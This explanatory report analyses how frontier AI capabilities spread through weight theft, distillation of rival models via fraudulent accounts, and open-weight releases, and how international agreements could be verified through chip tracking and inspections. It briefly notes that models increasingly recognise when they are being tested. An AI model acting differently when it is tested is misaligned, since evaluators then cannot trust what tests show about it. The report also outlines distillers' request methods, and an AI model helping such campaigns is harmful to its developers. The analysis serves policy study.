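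The best-known incidents involve leaks of model weights or the theft of other secrets. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone posted the weights on an internet forum. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he worked with Chinese companies. Such cases are weak evidence of how often states steal weights, because the owner may never notice a theft, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

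Theft is the most complete form of copying, and it may be the only way to obtain the model itself when its developer keeps it secret. A rival can get much of the benefit with less risk by asking questions of a model that is sold to the public.

### Distillation from a rival's service

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of sending more than 16 million requests to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and 150,000 from DeepSeek. The developers concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as writing software and using other programs to complete long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which produces a training signal for another model. In other requests, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step.

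Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts and replace each account Anthropic closes. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

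In June Anthropic accused people connected with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. By September Anthropic had counted campaigns from seven Chinese laboratories since its first disclosure, according to the Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of widespread distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

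The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and nobody has published the server logs or training data that would let outsiders check the accusations. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He also pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own. Large-scale distillation has therefore probably taken place, but how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model is uncertain.

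Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic reported in the autumn that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. But according to anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK, DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by switching to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had looser defences. If that is right, one company's defences mostly move the copying elsewhere, and a government that wanted to stop it would need every leading developer to take similar precautions. Distillers have also bought records of conversations from legitimate users, according to Tom's Hardware, and a developer cannot block those requests without blocking its own customers.

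### Published weights and the measured lag

A state can get frontier capabilities without theft or false accounts by waiting for a comparable open-weight model. Several organisations have measured how long this takes.

The best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

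The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled the test results to see how much the scores might vary by chance, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so on scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

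*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only models' ability to attack computer systems. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts allowed at each, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of open models from most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

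| Measurement | Abilities tested | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many, combined in one index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks, combined in one index | 6 to 7 months |

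The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies. The October study used GLM-5.3, a successor to the model AISI tested. Since the organisations used different tasks, the larger figure does not show that the lag in cyber abilities had grown since July.

Most of the known errors would make the lag look too short. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have never seen, perhaps because the developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private ones may overstate it because testers run the open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance. Leading American developers also hold back some of their best models,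 and Epoch cannot score a model without enough public results. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its figures may slightly overstate the lag.

These studies measure how long an ability takes to reach the rest of the world by any route. They cannot show how much of an open model's ability came from distillation rather than from its developer's own research, so they cannot test the large role of diffusion in Gan's model.

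The wait also depends on developers continuing to publish open models. Späth thinks the gap between frontier and open models depends on the contest between companies protecting their models and others trying to reproduce them. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing could lengthen the wait by telling its developers to stop publishing. But it could not take back the models they have already released, because anyone can keep and redistribute them. Users can also remove their safeguards.

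### Algorithms and the falling compute threshold

The spread of methods is the hardest form of copying to stop. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering does much better at mathematics and programming. It kept the method secret, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, and published a description of its own training method. Part of what DeepSeek learned from OpenAI was that the approach worked, which no security measure can hide once the product is on sale.

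Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year. Later estimates are about sixfold a year, and some range from 16-fold to 60-fold. The highest are for matching an ability that some model already has, so they may include gains that followers made by using the leader's outputs and published work.

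If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP will take 10^24 FLOP after ln 100 / ln r years.

| Yearly reduction in the computation required | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^24 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, which governments and large companies can afford, while 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million, which a university department can afford. The American rule on rented computing takes effect at roughly 330 chips, which could perform 10^24 operations in about five weeks but would need ten years to perform 10^26.

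Epoch AI also estimates the computation used to train individual models, which allows a rough check on these rates. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of what OpenAI used for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. V3 still scored higher on Epoch's index, which implies that the computation needed for a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year. More recently, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored only about two points below GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, with about an eleventh of the estimated computation. Taken literally, that is a reduction of more than 100-fold a year. But Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot could have trained K2.5 on the outputs of GPT-5 or similar models. The rate is so uncertain that a government could not safely plan on having four years when it might have only one.

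### What a copier still lacks

A copier still needs computing power, which is the main objection to treating copying as decisive. Someone who steals a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 H100s just to hold it in memory, and many more to use it as a frontier developer would. AISI estimates that a cyberattack run in which GLM-5.2 processed 100 million tokens (pieces of words) cost about $46, so ten thousand such runs a day would cost about $460,000. A state that wanted AI to do much of its scientific research or run a large part of its economy would need big data centres whether it had built the model or stolen it.

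The weights also do not contain the data, software and failed experiments behind them. A thief can adapt the model to new tasks and use it to help with research, but still has to learn how to train a better one. A distiller depends even more on the original developer. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's new model suggests that it wanted a continuing supply of better answers. If the leader stopped developing new models, distillation could help a follower catch up but would then give it nothing new to learn from.

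Anthropic also argues that distillation itself requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. This is less convincing for training on the collected answers, which takes little computing power compared with building the model that learns from them. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported had contained 10,000 tokens, they would total about 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. Chips matter more for building the underlying model and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

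Copying may also fail to reproduce the abilities that worry governments most. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks. It was the best open-weight model yet tested, but it remained far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest stages of turning Chrome browser flaws into working attacks. The article suggests distillation as a possible reason. That is plausible, because American developers block many requests for help with attacks, so a distiller would collect few good examples. In its own assessment, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

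A shortage of computing power matters much less to someone who needs to run the model only a few times. A run of 100 million tokens on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was weaker than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attacks, cost AISI an estimated $1.19. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. An earlier Epoch study found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Chip controls can therefore keep a copier from using AI on the scale of a great power while doing little to stop it from carrying out individual cyberattacks.

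### Why controls on copying become harder to enforce

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models what happens to controls on a dangerous ability after one developer has demonstrated it. Each potential user compares what the ability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more states, companies and groups find the ability worth acquiring. The authorities are willing to let some of them have it and must stop the rest. The number they must stop grows, and the controls fail when stopping them takes more work than the authorities can sustain. This can happen even if no one makes a mistake or changes policy.

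Invented numbers can illustrate the timing. Suppose an ability costs $100 million to reproduce and the cost falls sixfold each year. With each drop, the number of actors who want the ability triples. The authorities tolerate five of them and can restrain another 50.

| Year | Cost | Actors who want the ability | Actors the authorities must restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 5 | 0 |
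| 1 | $17 million | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | $2.8 million | 45 | 40 |
| 3 | $0.5 million | 135 | 130 |

In this example, the controls fail after about 26 months. Export controls that doubled the cost for everyone would postpone the failure by the time it takes the cost to halve, which is a little under five months. If the cost fell threefold each year, the delay would be seven and a half months, and if it fell 60-fold, only two. Restraining twice as many actors with the same resources would postpone the failure by seven months.

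Sytsma similarly concludes that measures that raise the cost of acquiring a capability, such as export controls and rules on access to cloud computing, delay its spread for a limited time. They mainly affect actors for whom the capability is barely worth its cost. Authorities can extend the delay by investing in enforcement whose cost rises little as the number of actors grows. Checking every data centre's customers, as the American rule on rented computing now requires, costs more with each new data centre. Controlling the few factories that make advanced chips avoids that added cost but does not affect chips already sold.

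The model fits the spread of dangerous capabilities to smaller states and groups better than it fits China. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power values it far more than any cost export controls are likely to impose. It may be unable to buy enough chips, but higher prices will not make it lose interest.

Sytsma recommends using the time to add protections at later steps between a model and its harmful use, especially by controlling the other inputs a harmful project needs. Someone with instructions for making a dangerous virus, for example, may still have to order synthetic DNA, and suppliers can screen the order. Cyberattacks have fewer inputs to control because the attacker needs little besides a computer, so the time is more useful for repairing vulnerable software. Neither controlling inputs nor repairing software slows frontier development.

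### What copying does to each tool

Sanctions imposed after a breach can make the state poorer, but they cannot take away the AI model it has copied. This is why the required chance of timely detection rose so steeply in the minimal model when a caught state kept its software. A threat made before the breach can still deter, especially if it covers something the copier will need later, such as chips. It does little against distillation while the accused company and its government deny that anything happened. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the distillation dispute to contain its AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware, so punishing copying could also damage the talks on which an agreement depends.

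No one can completely verify that a state has given up a model, because it may have kept a copy. A hidden copy loses value quickly during ordinary competition, because open models will match it within months, but it would keep its value under a worldwide pause, since nobody would be building anything better. An agreement is more reliable if it restricts how states use their chips, because no one can know how many model files they hold.

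Monitoring how people use a model is difficult for the same reason. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that inspections modelled on nuclear safeguards are no longer enough once a capable model can run without a connection to a large data centre. Outsiders then cannot detect that a user is working on a weapon or enforce the model's safeguards. The argument concerns use by small groups and does not rule out monitoring the much larger installations that train frontier models.

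A reward loses value when the state can download the same benefit for free. If Washington offered a Gulf state access to its best models in return for restraint, the state would gain only several months' use of them before a comparable open model appeared. Chips, electricity and engineering help remain valuable because the state cannot copy them. But free models also make restraint easier to accept. Späth argues that states other than the United States and China can get all the AI they need for strategic purposes without developing frontier models. Such a state gives up little by promising not to train one, so a modest reward may be enough. This does not apply to the United States and China, which would be giving up their position at the frontier.

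Copying also weakens security guarantees. A promise of protection against one named rival would cover less of the danger if many groups could obtain the same cyber tools, and the victim of an attack might not know who had used them.

Any bargain to slow development would therefore have to include secure storage of weights. Two governments that pause at the same level gain little if a third steals the models and continues from there. As in Gan's model, better protection also slows the follower and so gives each side more time to respond to cheating. Rivals have cooperated on such protection before. From 1991 the United States paid for equipment and training to help Russia and other former Soviet republics secure their nuclear weapons and materials. American help with the security of Chinese AI laboratories would be harder to accept, because those who design the security may learn how to defeat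 it. The two governments would also have to agree on whether developers may continue to publish weights, since there is no point in protecting weights from theft if they are about to be published.

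## Whether a hidden project could be detected

Proposals for checking a limit on frontier AI focus on chips because nobody can count the copies of a model. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what their owners use them for, and to find any that a state had not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus mostly on chips that inspectors already know about. Yet an agreement is likely to fail first because of hidden chips, since violations become harder to detect as they require fewer chips.

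*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It outlines six layers of monitoring: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle catch a violation without the others. If three independent layers each had a 20 percent chance of catching a secret project in time, their combined chance would be 49 percent, above the 32 percent needed to deter cheating in Gan's example. The layers are not fully independent, however, because a state that can keep its staff loyal weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

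### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to monitor because so few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors there could record each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre, and its owner would have to report any later sale or move. Scher and Thiergart wrote the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so they have an interest in showing that inspectors could verify a halt. A registry would reveal how many chips each buyer purchases, which companies often keep secret, but nothing about the buyers' models.

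A registry that starts now would miss many chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but around a million of the chips without a named owner. Most owners of those remaining chips probably have nothing to hide, but 3 percent of the chips would be enough for a frontier project. Smuggled chips add to the problem.

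The gap would shrink as old chips wear out if the registry covered every new one. The registry would therefore have to include the factories that make Huawei's chips, and outsiders cannot inspect those without Beijing's consent.

### Finding data centres from outside

A state can search for large data centres without anyone's permission. Satellite images show the cooling equipment a large site needs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. This threshold rests on one public test, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

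A site with 10,000 H100s running at the usual 40 percent of their top speed takes nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. A much smaller site could not finish a run of this size within a year. Sites that could carry out a frontier run alone are therefore large, and satellites can currently find most of them. Satellite images reveal little private information because they show only the outside of a building.

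Electricity records can narrow the search. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. But cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw large, steady loads, so inspectors cannot tell from the records that a site trains AI. They would also have to get the records from electricity companies in the state they were inspecting.

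A state that hides its project is harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres might work if inspectors only needed to find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they consider tracking the chips more reliable.

### Checking what declared chips do

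Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can work out the most computation it could have done. A site with 30,000 H100s has about 263 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million of them. The owner declares how it used the chips, and inspectors check these declarations until too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run.

| Share of the year's chip-hours that inspectors must confirm | Limit of 10^26 operations | Limit of 10^25 operations |
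|---|---|---|
| Site with 30,000 H100s | 74 percent | 97 percent |
| Site with 100,000 H100s | 92 percent | 99 percent |

If developers can spread one run over several sites, inspectors must add up the unexplained time at all of them, which makes the requirement even stricter.

A declaration is of little use unless someone checks it. The European Union, the United States and China already require some developers to report on their own systems, but *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that these reports do not replace outside verification. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on other computers and compare the results. Power meters would help them estimate the site's total computation, and network taps would show whether the data passing between chips matched the declared work. Baker and colleagues consider these devices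 the best way to adapt existing chips, since some versions need no change to the chips. However, a state could probably get round them until engineers build and test better ones.

Network taps and repeated runs are also the most intrusive checks, because they handle the developer's code, data and weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) proposes protecting this material by installing simple monitoring hardware in each data centre and building a separate, shared data centre that both sides have examined. The shared data centre would analyse the records and release only the conclusion.

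Limiting the connections between groups of chips would reveal much less. Training one model across several groups means sending large weight updates between them, while answering users' questions mostly means sending text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a slow link to everything else. At one byte per parameter, a full update to a trillion-parameter model would take 22 hours over a 100-megabit line, but the same line could carry text for tens of thousands of users at once. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. The method becomes less reliable if developers learn to train with much less communication.

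Inspectors would find it harder to check a limit on what a model can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the survey still calls measuring frontier models' abilities a difficult problem, but adds that tests might catch up if an agreement slowed progress. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

### Security features and location checks on chips

Some AI chips already contain a secret key that identifies them and a protected mode that runs only approved code. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart say that current chips are probably not secure enough for this if the state that wants to cheat holds them, and the MIRI draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says the same. The buyer also has to trust the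 manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied.

A location check is a simpler use of a chip's key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip sends back its identity, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away, which rules out China if the server is in Singapore. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because network traffic also causes delays. The check does not reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern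 For Chips* describes an even less intrusive version, in which neighbouring machines confirm only that they are still together.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, compares several ways of locating chips and recommends signals of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. According to the report, the system should provide leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

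The closest thing to a field test is Nvidia's tracking of its chips. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, or roughly one in 200 of those Epoch counted. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery but has not said how it will enforce the rules or penalise violations, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The companies using Fleet Intelligence want to keep buying from Nvidia, so their use of it is weak evidence of how it would perform against a government trying to defeat it.

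Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and notify the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him Nvidia could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes his account more credible.

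Location checks were designed to catch smuggling. They do not show whether a chip is training a forbidden model, and the American proposals do not cover chips that Huawei makes and uses in China.

### Inspectors, informants and interviews

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can check a random sample of a site's registered chips and leave cameras to watch the rest. If 5 percent of the chips were missing, a sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time, whether the site had 10,000 chips or 100,000. Inspectors cannot tell from the count alone what the chips were computing, and they can count chips only at sites they are allowed to enter.

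The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever used this right. A similar right in an AI agreement might also go unused if governments were reluctant to accuse each other without strong evidence.

People who know about a secret project may reveal it, as an informant in Taiwan's nuclear programme did. A data centre depends on researchers, operators, equipment suppliers and the technicians who maintain its cooling. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. The American financial regulator has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, giving each between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collected. Inspectors could also interview staff, as they may under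 the Chemical Weapons Convention, and look for contradictions. Polygraph tests would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

The chance that someone reports a hidden project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 39 percent if 500 people know and 5 percent if 50 know. These numbers are invented, and a state would choose people it trusted and threaten the others. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as nearly ready to use but of unclear effectiveness.

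Informants can reveal far more than a violation, so a government may see a reward for whistleblowers as an invitation to spy. Iran objected on these grounds to the American reward for information about its nuclear programme.

### Time and cost

Two papers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimate what it would take to check exported chips: *Location Verification for AI Chips* and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. CSET also estimates this. The other estimates concern methods for an international agreement.

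| Method | Estimated time or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras at declared sites | Possible at once if states allow access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Less than a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Selected checks on exported chips | About a year | Avellar |
| Software that measures signal delays | Under $1 million to set up and run for several years | IAPS |
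| Location checks by signal, plus inspections | Affordable, but at a "non-trivial cost" | CSET |
| Secure monitoring devices added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, about another year to produce and install | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with much stronger security | At least two years, then more than a year to replace much of the existing stock | Scher and Thiergart |
| Rules on what data centres compute | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

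Scher and Thiergart published their estimates in November 2024, so the two-year minimum they gave for secure chips has already passed. Their estimates also assume strong political support. Baker and colleagues give no date, and their list of unsolved problems includes designing suitable sensors and confirming that a finished chip matches its published design.

The studies agree that the simpler methods are available now and that detailed checks of computation are years away. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Scher worked on both the Oxford and MIRI reports.

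### When a violation needs fewer chips

Monitoring might not be ready before projects become too small to find. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a training run that now takes nine and a half months on 10,000 H100s would, in 2.6 years, take the same time on only 100. A site that small looks like an ordinary commercial building from above and in electricity records. Harack and colleagues envision five years of preparation, which could be too long if the limit is set at today's frontier.

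A limit on more powerful systems would allow more time. Each tenfold increase in the computation they require adds about 1.3 years, if that requirement keeps falling at the same rate. An agreement could also slow this decline by restricting research. Some detection methods do not depend on the size of the project. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors can keep tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones when the limit is lowered, although this costs more.

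A state could also divide training among many small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will cause little loss of efficiency, and they design their checks to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Satellites are much less useful in that case, but a chip registry still works because the chips come from the same few factories wherever their owners install them.

### Checking limits on research

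Research leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre. Scher cites a study of the methods used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of these methods with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. A single server with eight H100s can perform that many operations in less than four days, and Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

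However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models. A secret laboratory would need larger runs to find out which of its ideas are useful, and those runs are easier to notice. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs at declared data centres and look for methods that nobody has published or registered. A laboratory might still make a discovery in secret, but it could not use that discovery at a monitored site without prompting questions from inspectors. This review would not catch a state that also had a large hidden data centre.

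The review is one of 28 measures in Scher's catalogue. AI systems could scan a developer's code for banned research and report only possible violations, and auditors could work permanently inside the leading companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Inspectors could also look for models that improve more than their declared computation and methods explain. Many of the measures carry political risks, and Scher warns that governments might use them to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

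The supply of skilled people currently limits secret research. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, few enough for authorities to watch the most important ones. If research became a crime, Scher guesses that total effort might fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. Effort would probably fall less in a state whose own government had ordered the research.

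If AI systems did most of the research, a hidden project would need chips but few people, so there would be fewer potential informants and fewer unusual hires. The chips might also be hard to find, because running a model takes far fewer of them than training one. Scher sees one advantage in automation, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people. For instance, inspectors could restrict declared chips to approved models, but nobody can yet prove that a model cannot do AI research. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if it began before AI systems could do most of the research.

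### What inspection gives away

Even effective monitoring may be unacceptable to the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is rare. A government will limit its own weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same, but the access it needs may also reveal the rival's other weapons or weaknesses. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to expose cheating but not enough to endanger the inspected state. Sometimes no such level exists, even though both governments would prefer the agreement to an arms race.

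This argument applies well to AI in some respects. A frontier data centre contains model weights that someone could steal, and it may serve an army or an intelligence agency. A detailed plan of its power and cooling systems would help a saboteur. Gan's model leaves out these dangers, so it may overestimate how much monitoring governments would accept.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe claimed in 2025 that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors need closer access if they cannot easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and that access exposes more information if the technology is used across much of the economy and the armed forces. AI has both problems. The same chips, and sometimes the same model, can serve a bank and plan military operations on the same day.

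One proposed remedy is a cartel of states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. It could be powerful because so few companies make frontier models and the chips those models require. But armies want the best commercial models and developers want military contracts, so both states and companies would have to give up something they value.

The dead zone is a greater obstacle to limits on military AI than to limits on frontier training, because inspectors can check the size of a training run without knowing whether the model is for military or civilian use. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that rules on data centres could become verifiable within five years, but that rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to check. The kind of cartel Vaynman and Volpe propose could still help, because inspectors could enter civilian data centres more freely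 if no military work took place there. Military sites would then need at least a limit on their number of chips, because a state could otherwise move its frontier project into one of them.

Engineers reply that inspectors can check a claim without seeing the information behind it. For example, a developer could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its model at several points during training. Each fingerprint is a short number calculated from the model file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Inspectors would later pick a section of the training at random, and a computer that both sides had examined would repeat it and report only whether the result matched the developer's fingerprint.

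This approach has support in both China and the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes that cryptography can already prove that an event took place without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo suggests that the US and China first agree on a short list of claims to check and keep everything else private. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also includes proof-based checks among its proposals but notes that the available methods vary in maturity.

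New ways of limiting inspectors' access have helped rivals before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors stationed at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk examined what left the gates without watching production inside. It is unclear whether better technology would help in the same way with AI. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that people working on verification disagreed about how far a finished system would change governments' decisions.

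Privacy-preserving checks also need hardware that both governments trust, and each has reason to fear that the other has tampered with it. Harack and colleagues expect a shared data centre to solve much of this problem, because both sides could examine its equipment before using it. A shared data centre would not help find undeclared chips, however. If one government suspects that a military base contains a secret data centre, its inspectors have to go inside to check, and they may see other secrets there.

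## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that finds a threatening AI project in a rival state can impose sanctions or speed up its own development, but the project keeps running in the meantime. Sabotage could stop the project directly, without the rival's agreement. In Root's games, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, and both are worse off for it. Supporters of deterrence hope the threat alone would be enough, because neither country would start a project it expected the other to wreck.

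### The argument for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could develop weapons that overcame even a nuclear deterrent. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Because either outcome would threaten a rival's survival, they expect the rival to disable the project rather than wait to see which happens.

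Superintelligence Strategy treats an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors, as the most worrying route to superintelligence. It gives the example of an AI system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

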